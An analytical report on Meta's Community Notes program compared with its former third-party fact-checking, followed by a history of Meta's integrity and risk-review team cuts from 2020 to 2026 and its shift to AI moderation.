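In September 2026, Meta said that its Community Notes program had more than 1.4 million contributors and had produced more than 50,000 notes, and that more than 200 million people in the United States had seen a note in July. It also said that the daily number of notes was double that of the old fact-checks.

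The contributor count includes everyone who joined, whether or not they take part. Meta has published only about one note for every 28 contributors. In September 2025 it reported that it had published about 6% of proposed notes.

The total of 200 million viewers is impressive, but it includes anyone who glimpsed a banner once in a month. It does not show whether people read the note, or how many saw the post before the note appeared.

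Meta has published fifty thousand notes since April 2025, an average of about 96 a day, and by the autumn of 2026 it was publishing about 240 a day. That is close to the rate on X. *Community Notes Across Platforms* (Arora, Aouidef and Goel, 2026) reports that about 1,860 X posts from one week in May 2026 received a note, or 266 a day.

Meta's claim to have doubled the volume of fact-checks is more doubtful. If 240 notes a day is twice the old volume, the American fact-checkers were responsible for about 120 labels a day. But Mündges points out that Meta put fact-check labels on 49.34 million pieces of content in the European Union in 2025, about 135,000 a day. The EU's larger market and greater number of fact-checkers cannot explain a gap this large. The likely reason is that Meta's comparison leaves out copies of the same post. Under the old program, software applied one rating to every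 matching post, while Community Notes contributors have to write and rate a new note for each copy.

Copies matter because the same false claims keep reappearing. Arora and colleagues searched Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, for 340 claims that had received notes on X. They found 140 and proposed reusing notes that contributors have already approved. X already does this for matching images and videos.

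Indicator has also tested which posts get notes. In *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, Mantzarlis (2026) checked the Instagram posts that AFP's US bureau had debunked since April 2025 and found that only 3.0% carried a note, compared with 20.5% on X. The posts without notes included false claims about children's vaccines and about voter fraud in New York's mayoral election. Meta replied that its program was newer than X's and needed time.

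This is the best available evidence that notes have not replaced the American fact-checkers' work, but the test favors the fact-checkers because they chose the list. It covers only one organization and one of Meta's three platforms, and it doesn't count notes on posts that AFP ignored or could not have rated under Meta's old exemption for politicians.

A second analysis, *Meta's election Community Notes caught politicians* (Mantzarlis, 2026), looked at what contributors do choose. It used an AI model to sort 6,519 notes published in the month before the 2026 midterm elections. About a quarter were about US politics. A few corrected politicians, but many of the notes offered opinions or unnecessary context instead of checking a fact, so a count of notes overstates the amount of fact-checking. The analysis covers only published notes, so it can't show how many accurate political notes failed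 to win agreement.

### Whether fact-check labels worked better

Fact-check labels work in experiments. Slaughter and colleagues cite studies in which labels made people less likely to believe false posts and less willing to share them. Wojcik and colleagues cite evidence that the effect of fact-checks on beliefs lasts and holds across countries.

There is much less evidence from real platforms. Chuai and colleagues note that earlier field studies had not measured how fact-checking affects the spread of posts, mainly because researchers lacked data on when labels appeared and how reposts changed. The effect of X's Community Notes is therefore better documented than the effect of the program Meta ended.

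The old program also had serious limits. A fact-check can take hours or days, and the Board found in an earlier opinion that fact-checkers never reviewed the overwhelming majority of the posts in their queues. Many Americans distrusted the fact-checkers. Users generally view notes more favorably than simple misinformation flags, partly because notes explain what is wrong, according to research reviewed in *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2025).

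A Community Note may be at least as persuasive as a fact-checker's label to readers who see it. But the old program did not need opposing sides to agree, it covered copies of the posts it checked, and Meta demoted posts that fact-checkers rated false. These are large advantages for the most divisive and most repeated claims.

### Running both systems

The two systems have different weaknesses, which is a good reason for keeping both. Volunteers can cover opinions, politicians and posts that professionals don't have time to check. Professionals can rule on claims that split the volunteers, and they produce articles that volunteers can cite. The European Fact-Checking Standards Network proposed a "fast lane" in which notes from certified fact-checkers would get automatic approval or extra weight. This would get notes published sooner, but also revive the complaint that Meta gives a few organizations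 special authority.

In March 2026 the Board published an opinion on expanding Community Notes abroad. It welcomed notes as a way to add context without restricting speech, but had serious doubts about using them as the main defense against harmful misinformation. It advised Meta to leave out countries in crisis or conflict and those with a history of large disinformation networks, at least at first. It also advised leaving out repressive countries until Meta could prove that it protects contributors' identities. The Board did not judge how well notes work in the United States. Meta had given it only a few high-level figures, in confidence.

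In June Meta said it was "implementing in part" the Board's recommendation. In its *Community Notes PAO*, Meta promised to consider the Board's criteria and keep the Board informed, but said only that its own criteria "may include" the risk matrix the Board had asked to see.

Three months later Meta began its test in 16 Latin American countries. Users can sign up as contributors, but no notes are public yet, and fact-checkers still work there. Meta gave no timeline for replacing them, according to The Straits Times. The Board responded the next day, urging Meta not to treat notes as "a direct replacement for fact-checking".

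The list includes Nicaragua and Venezuela, which have long records of repression. A test without public notes is less risky than a launch, but contributors there still depend on Meta to keep their identities secret. Mündges points out that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

Some fact-checking organizations may shrink or close before it is clear whether Community Notes can do their work. Their 2026 contracts with Meta are reportedly smaller, and 7.8% of organizations depend on the company for almost all of their funding. In an IFCN survey cited by Stewart and colleagues, 30% of respondents expected to publish less because of Meta's decision, 29% expected to cut jobs and 8% thought they might close. Some of these predictions may have been too pessimistic. But if the only fact-checking organization in a language closed, Community Notes volunteers would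 also lose a source.

### The data that would settle the question

Meta told the Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, including every note's text, ratings and status history. By November 2026 it was publishing only a page with about 40 recent notes, and it declined to tell Mantzarlis what it planned to do.

The promised data would let researchers count the accurate notes that never appear and measure how long the others take to appear. To compare notes with fact-checks, they would also need to know how many views each post received before and after its note. They would need to know how many posts the old American program labelled (including copies), how long each label took, and how much demotion reduced views.

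Meta could also use the Latin American test to compare fact-checkers and contributors directly, since both now work in the same countries. For each post that a fact-checker rates false, Meta could publish whether contributors agreed on a note, how much earlier or later they did so, and how many people saw the post in between.

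## What happened to Meta's internal safety teams from 2020 to 2026

In 2020 Facebook, as Meta was then called, had a Civic Integrity team of about 300 people who worked on political misinformation and on protecting elections around the world. The team was involved in some of the company's most disputed decisions, including how to handle Donald Trump's posts. In early December, a month after the US election, Facebook moved its members into a larger organization, Central Integrity, under Guy Rosen, a vice president, as Heath reported in *Facebook Splits Up Unit At Center of Contested Election Decisions*. Frances Haugen, a product manager on the team who later leaked internal documents, said this was when she stopped trusting the company to invest enough "to keep Facebook from being dangerous", according to CBS News' *Whistleblower* (2021). Monika Bickert, Facebook's head of content policy,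 replied in a television interview transcribed by Media Matters, "we didn't dissolve that team", and said it had become part of a bigger one. Rosen (2021), in *Our Comprehensive Approach to Protecting the US 2020 Elections Through Inauguration Day*, added that Facebook had designed its election work to last until the new president took office. Facebook kept the staff but gave up the separate department, and the two sides mainly dispute whether the work suffered.

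### The cuts of 2022 and 2023

Meta next disbanded a much smaller team, Responsible Innovation, in September 2022. It had about two dozen engineers, ethics specialists and others. Margaret Stewart, a vice president, had set it up in 2018 to look for potential harms in everything the company built, with help from academics, users and outside privacy specialists. Meta said it was still committed to the team's goals and would reassign most of the staff, but did not guarantee all of them a job, according to Taylor (2022), in *Meta axes team responsible for considering the downside to its own products*. That July Meta had reported its first fall in revenue since going public, and its shares had lost more than half their value since January.

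The mass layoffs started two months later, in November 2022, when Meta announced 11,000 job cuts. It announced 10,000 more in March 2023, bringing the total to about 24% of its peak workforce of 87,000. Those who left included people who had worked against disinformation and troll campaigns during the 2022 midterm elections, according to Business Insider's *Meta laid off staff on disinformation teams responsible for election safety* (2023). Meta responded that protecting the 2024 US elections was "one of our top priorities".

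In April 2023 Meta laid off most of a misinformation team of about 50 people. A Meta spokesperson said the remaining members were moving to other trust and safety teams doing similar work, according to International Business Times' *Most Of Meta's Anti-Misinformation Team Laid Off Amid Oversight Board Call Out*. The same week, the Oversight Board recommended that Meta study how its feed and recommendation systems amplified harmful health misinformation. CNBC reported that the cuts also ended work on a nearly finished tool for fact-checkers.

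Zuckerberg wanted a higher ratio of engineers to other staff. According to *‘It’s an especially bad time’* (Duffy, 2023), he promised that Meta would keep meeting "all our critical and legal obligations". Most of its US work on elections and misinformation was voluntary, so the promise of legal compliance did little to protect it.

### Who approves a new feature

Until 2025, human reviewers at Meta had to approve a feature before a product team could release it to billions of users. They checked whether it could violate users' privacy, harm minors, or spread misleading or toxic content. Soon after the January 2025 announcement, Meta told employees that it was changing this system. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* describes internal documents showing that the company planned to automate up to 90% of these risk reviews.

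Under the new procedure, the product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. In most cases an AI system immediately returns a list of risks and the requirements for addressing them. The team can launch once it has itself confirmed that it meets the requirements. People still review some projects, including some that involve new kinds of risk, but human review is no longer the default, and the product team decides whether to ask for it.

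Meta said it was automating only "low-risk decisions", that people would still handle novel and complex issues, and that it audited the automated decisions. But the documents showed it was considering automation for youth risk, AI safety, violent content and the spread of falsehoods. Human review of difficult cases also depends on product teams recognizing them, and Meta judges those teams partly on how quickly they launch products.

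Zvika Krieger, who ran Responsible Innovation until 2022, told NPR that most product managers and engineers "are not privacy experts" and have little incentive to become good at spotting risks. Krieger said some earlier self-assessments at Meta had become "box-checking exercises" that missed significant problems. Katie Harbath, who spent a decade working on public policy at Facebook, was more positive about automation. She thought it could reduce duplicated effort and that a company that wanted both speed and quality would need it, as long as people checked the results.

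In October 2025 Meta cut more than 100 jobs from its risk organization, according to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), which drew on reporting by The New York Times. Michel Protti, the chief privacy officer for products, told staff that a more automated process had given more accurate and reliable results, so some areas needed fewer people, according to Shibu (2025) in *Meta Lays Off Risk Employees As Technology Takes Over Jobs*. A spokesperson said the cuts reflected "the maturity of our program". The Week said another likely reason was that executives were frustrated with the risk team for slowing product development.

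### AI moderation and the 2026 layoffs

Meta then began to automate more of the work of moderators, who judge published posts. In March 2026 it announced that it would deploy more advanced AI systems over the next few years, wherever they consistently did better than its current methods. Meta (2026) reported that in early tests the systems found twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes, and caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had noticed. People would still decide the riskiest cases, such as appeals against account closures and reports to the police.

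The company would also rely less on outside contractors. It had long paid firms such as Accenture to supply human moderators, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

The Oversight Board's co-chairs (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues) wrote in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* that the plan could reduce wrongful removals, improve moderation in neglected languages and spare people from looking at horrific material. But they warned that AI systems still struggled with sarcasm, humor and coded language. They urged Meta to publish its test results and accept independent oversight.

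On 20 May 2026 Meta laid off about 8,000 people, or 10% of its staff, including members of its integrity teams. It told the laid-off employees that the cuts would "offset the other investments we're making", according to VCPost's *Meta Claims Layoffs Are Part of ‘Continued Effort’* (2026). Meta planned to spend $125 billion to $145 billion on AI infrastructure that year, and it moved another 7,000 employees into AI work the same week.

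A Reuters investigation, summarized in Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI*, found that executives had considered larger layoffs, shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, and had planned a second wave for November. Zuckerberg called off the second wave hours before the first began. Meta confirmed that it had considered such cuts but did not name the teams, so it is unclear whether they included safety staff.

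In June the Financial Times reported that large language models had taken over about half of Meta's requests for human review. For some types of content, Meta wanted AI to handle more than 90% by the end of the year. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the 50% figure to 2025, while a Chinese summary of the same report, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), dates it to 2026. The later date is more likely because Meta didn't announce the rollout until March 2026.

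Meta's shift from human reviewers to AI moderation could save it billions of dollars a year, but the company denied that money was the reason. It said that, on average, the models made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Some employees said Meta was moving too fast and had too few ways to measure how well the models worked, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers*.

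By November employees were making more serious complaints, telling The Guardian that "skeleton teams" were now moderating the platforms and that the AI often missed nuance, especially in languages other than English, and removed posts that broke no rule. *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that one employee tried to contact several teams about a problem and found that Meta had disbanded them. Accounts of the interviews differ on the size of the cuts. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams had only two-thirds or half of their former staff, while bdnews24's *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) puts the reduction itself at half or two-thirds.

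Meta rejected the criticism and repeated its test results. Both sides could be right, because Meta's figure is an overall one. It means that the AI would make 87 mistakes on a set of posts where human reviewers would make 100, but the AI could still do much worse than people in a less widely spoken language. The test also compares only the decisions, and some of the employees' complaints were about what happens after a wrong decision. One employee said it had become much harder to reach anybody who could fix a complicated case, even for users who knew someone at Meta.

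Some outside evidence suggests that wrongful removals have become more common. Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship, recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in all of 2025 and 657 in the first half of 2026. These figures cover only the cases the group knew about, and some of the accounts may have broken Meta's rules.

Human moderation had often been poor in smaller languages too. When anti-Muslim violence broke out in Sri Lanka in 2018, Facebook had "only two resource persons" to review posts in Sinhala, according to a consultancy cited in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital-rights network APC. APC still considers the loss of integrity staff dangerous for users in the region. But for some languages, a mediocre AI system might be better than what Meta had before.

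### Cost-cutting and duplicated work

If Meta had cut its safety teams only to save money, they would probably have shrunk at about the same rate as the rest of the company, and mostly when money was short. The table compares the reported cuts.

| Date | The company as a whole | Safety staff |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Growing quickly | Civic Integrity's 300 staff moved to other teams |
| September 2022 | Mass layoffs two months away | Responsible Innovation disbanded |
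| November 2022 to spring 2023 | 24% of peak staff cut | Most of a 50-person misinformation team affected |
| October 2025 | 600 jobs cut in the AI division | More than 100 risk jobs cut |
| May 2026 | 10% of staff cut | Some moderation teams reduced by at least a third, according to employees |

At the company-wide rate of 24%, the misinformation team would have lost 12 people, but the layoffs affected more than 25. This suggests that Meta valued some safety teams less than its other work. But journalists are more likely to report on the teams that were hit hardest, so the table can't show how Meta's safety staff fared overall.

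Financial pressure explains much of the timing of the cuts in 2022 and 2023. It doesn't explain what happened in 2020, or the 2025 decision to automate risk reviews, which came after annual revenue had nearly doubled from $85.9 billion in 2020 to $164.5 billion in 2024. In 2026 the financial pressure came from Meta's heavy spending on AI. Logothetis reports in *Meta lays off 8,000 as it bets on AI* that Umar Ruhi, a professor of digital transformation, saw that year's layoffs as a mixture of real restructuring around AI and "AI-washing", in which companies blame AI for job cuts they would have made anyway.

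Meta usually answered that other teams or software could do the same work. If so, the quality of the work should have stayed about the same with fewer people. This is plausible for routine risk reviews. Radical Compliance's *Facebook Cuts 100+ in Privacy, Risk Teams* points out that Meta hired heavily and bought 11 businesses in the early 2020s, so its old compliance process may well have been inefficient. Some staff from Civic Integrity and the misinformation team also continued similar work elsewhere in the company.

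The explanation is weaker for Responsible Innovation and the human risk reviewers, because part of their value came from being outside the product team. A product team that reviews its own feature may ask the same questions but be less willing to hear a bad answer. The employee who looked for other teams in 2026 found them gone, which also suggests that nobody had taken over some of their work. To settle the matter, outsiders would need to know how many problems each procedure caught before launch.

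### Political accommodation

The January 2025 decision fits well with the theory that Meta made the cuts to please Trump, but most of the earlier cuts don't. If that were the motive, the cuts should have started around his return to power and fallen mainly on work that Republicans disliked. But Facebook broke up Civic Integrity a month after Trump lost the 2020 election, and it disbanded Responsible Innovation and laid off election staff while Joe Biden was president.

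Fear of political criticism affected safety work before 2025. A researcher who resigned from Facebook wrote in a note that managers had "prematurely stifled or severely constrained" well-supported improvements, often because they feared how the public and policymakers would react. BuzzFeed News quoted the note in *Joel Kaplan’s Policy Team Sways Big Facebook Decisions Like Alex Jones Ban*. So politics may have weakened Civic Integrity, even though Trump's return cannot have caused its end.

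There is also little evidence that politics was the main cause of the later cuts. Automated risk reviews cover privacy and the safety of minors as well as misinformation, and Meta had an obvious commercial reason to launch products faster. The new political climate may have made the change less risky for the company.

### Authority and legal duties

The safety teams' lack of independent power explains more of what happened to them. Reviewers could delay a launch, which gave product teams and executives a reason to resent them, but could not stop Meta from abolishing their jobs or changing the review procedure. If this was the main problem, the teams' influence should have lasted only as long as executives thought it was worth the delays, and legally required work should have lasted longer.

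The rise and decline of the teams fits the first prediction. Public criticism after the 2016 election gave Meta a strong reason to invest in safety, and it invested heavily, but the criticism continued. Harbath told Duffy that Zuckerberg and other chief executives eventually ask, "is this worth the investment?" Katie Paul, who directs the Tech Transparency Project, a research group, said that Twitter's large cuts under Elon Musk had then "provided cover" for other companies. Both changes could have happened without the harm on Meta's platforms becoming less serious.

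Meta's privacy reviews are the best test of whether legal requirements protect safety work. Meta has had to review its products for privacy risks since a 2012 agreement with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law. In 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that agreement and accepted stricter privacy controls, with independent audits every other year until 2039. The reviews continue, but Responsible Innovation, which had no such legal backing, no longer exists.

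But the order did not preserve the reviewers' jobs or the old procedure. Radical Compliance notes that the staff Meta cut in October 2025 seemed to be responsible for complying with the order. Protti said that Meta was still meeting its obligations, and the reports on the cuts do not show that it had broken the order. A company can apparently keep a legally required review while replacing most of the people who do it. Because the order covers privacy, it does much less to protect work on elections or misinformation.

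Stricter law may have slowed the change in the European Union. Decisions about products and user data there were to stay with Meta's European headquarters in Ireland, according to an internal announcement seen by NPR. The EU's Digital Services Act requires large platforms to protect users from harmful content. But the announcement doesn't show how many people in Ireland still review products or how often they object. Fact-checking also continued in the EU after January 2025, but it continued in countries without a similar law as well, so the act cannot be the only reason.

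Falling revenue in 2022, and the cost and promise of AI from 2025, better explain the timing of Meta's actions than the safety teams' lack of independent authority does. Civic Integrity grew to 300 people under the same arrangement that later allowed Facebook to break it up. Because the teams had so little authority, their staff could do little about Meta's decisions.

### The comparison with AI companies

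In 2023, Jevin West, who studies misinformation at the University of Washington, told Duffy that "we're at a similar moment right now with generative AI" and that social media might have turned out a little better if companies had had such teams from the start. He thought AI companies were in such a tight race that they "probably don't want teams slowing them down". Something close to this happened to Meta's risk reviewers two years later.

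A former safety employee at Twitch, a livestreaming platform owned by Amazon, said that work on responsible AI doesn't bring in revenue directly, but that cutting it could hurt business in the long run because problems with AI would become more prominent.

Microsoft had just cut a team that helped its product developers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It said that hundreds of people still worked on these issues, including in newer teams that had grown significantly. Meta defended its own cuts in much the same way. Microsoft's decision also shows that a company without a controlling founder can close a safety team.

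Meta is only one company, and Zuckerberg can reverse a policy more easily than most chief executives because he controls most shareholder votes. The harms also differ, since Meta's integrity staff mostly dealt with what users posted and how its products spread it, while safety staff at an AI company may have to test what a model itself can do before anyone uses it. An AI company might keep that work longer if customers refused to buy an unreliable model, or drop it sooner if a test might delay a release when competitors were close.
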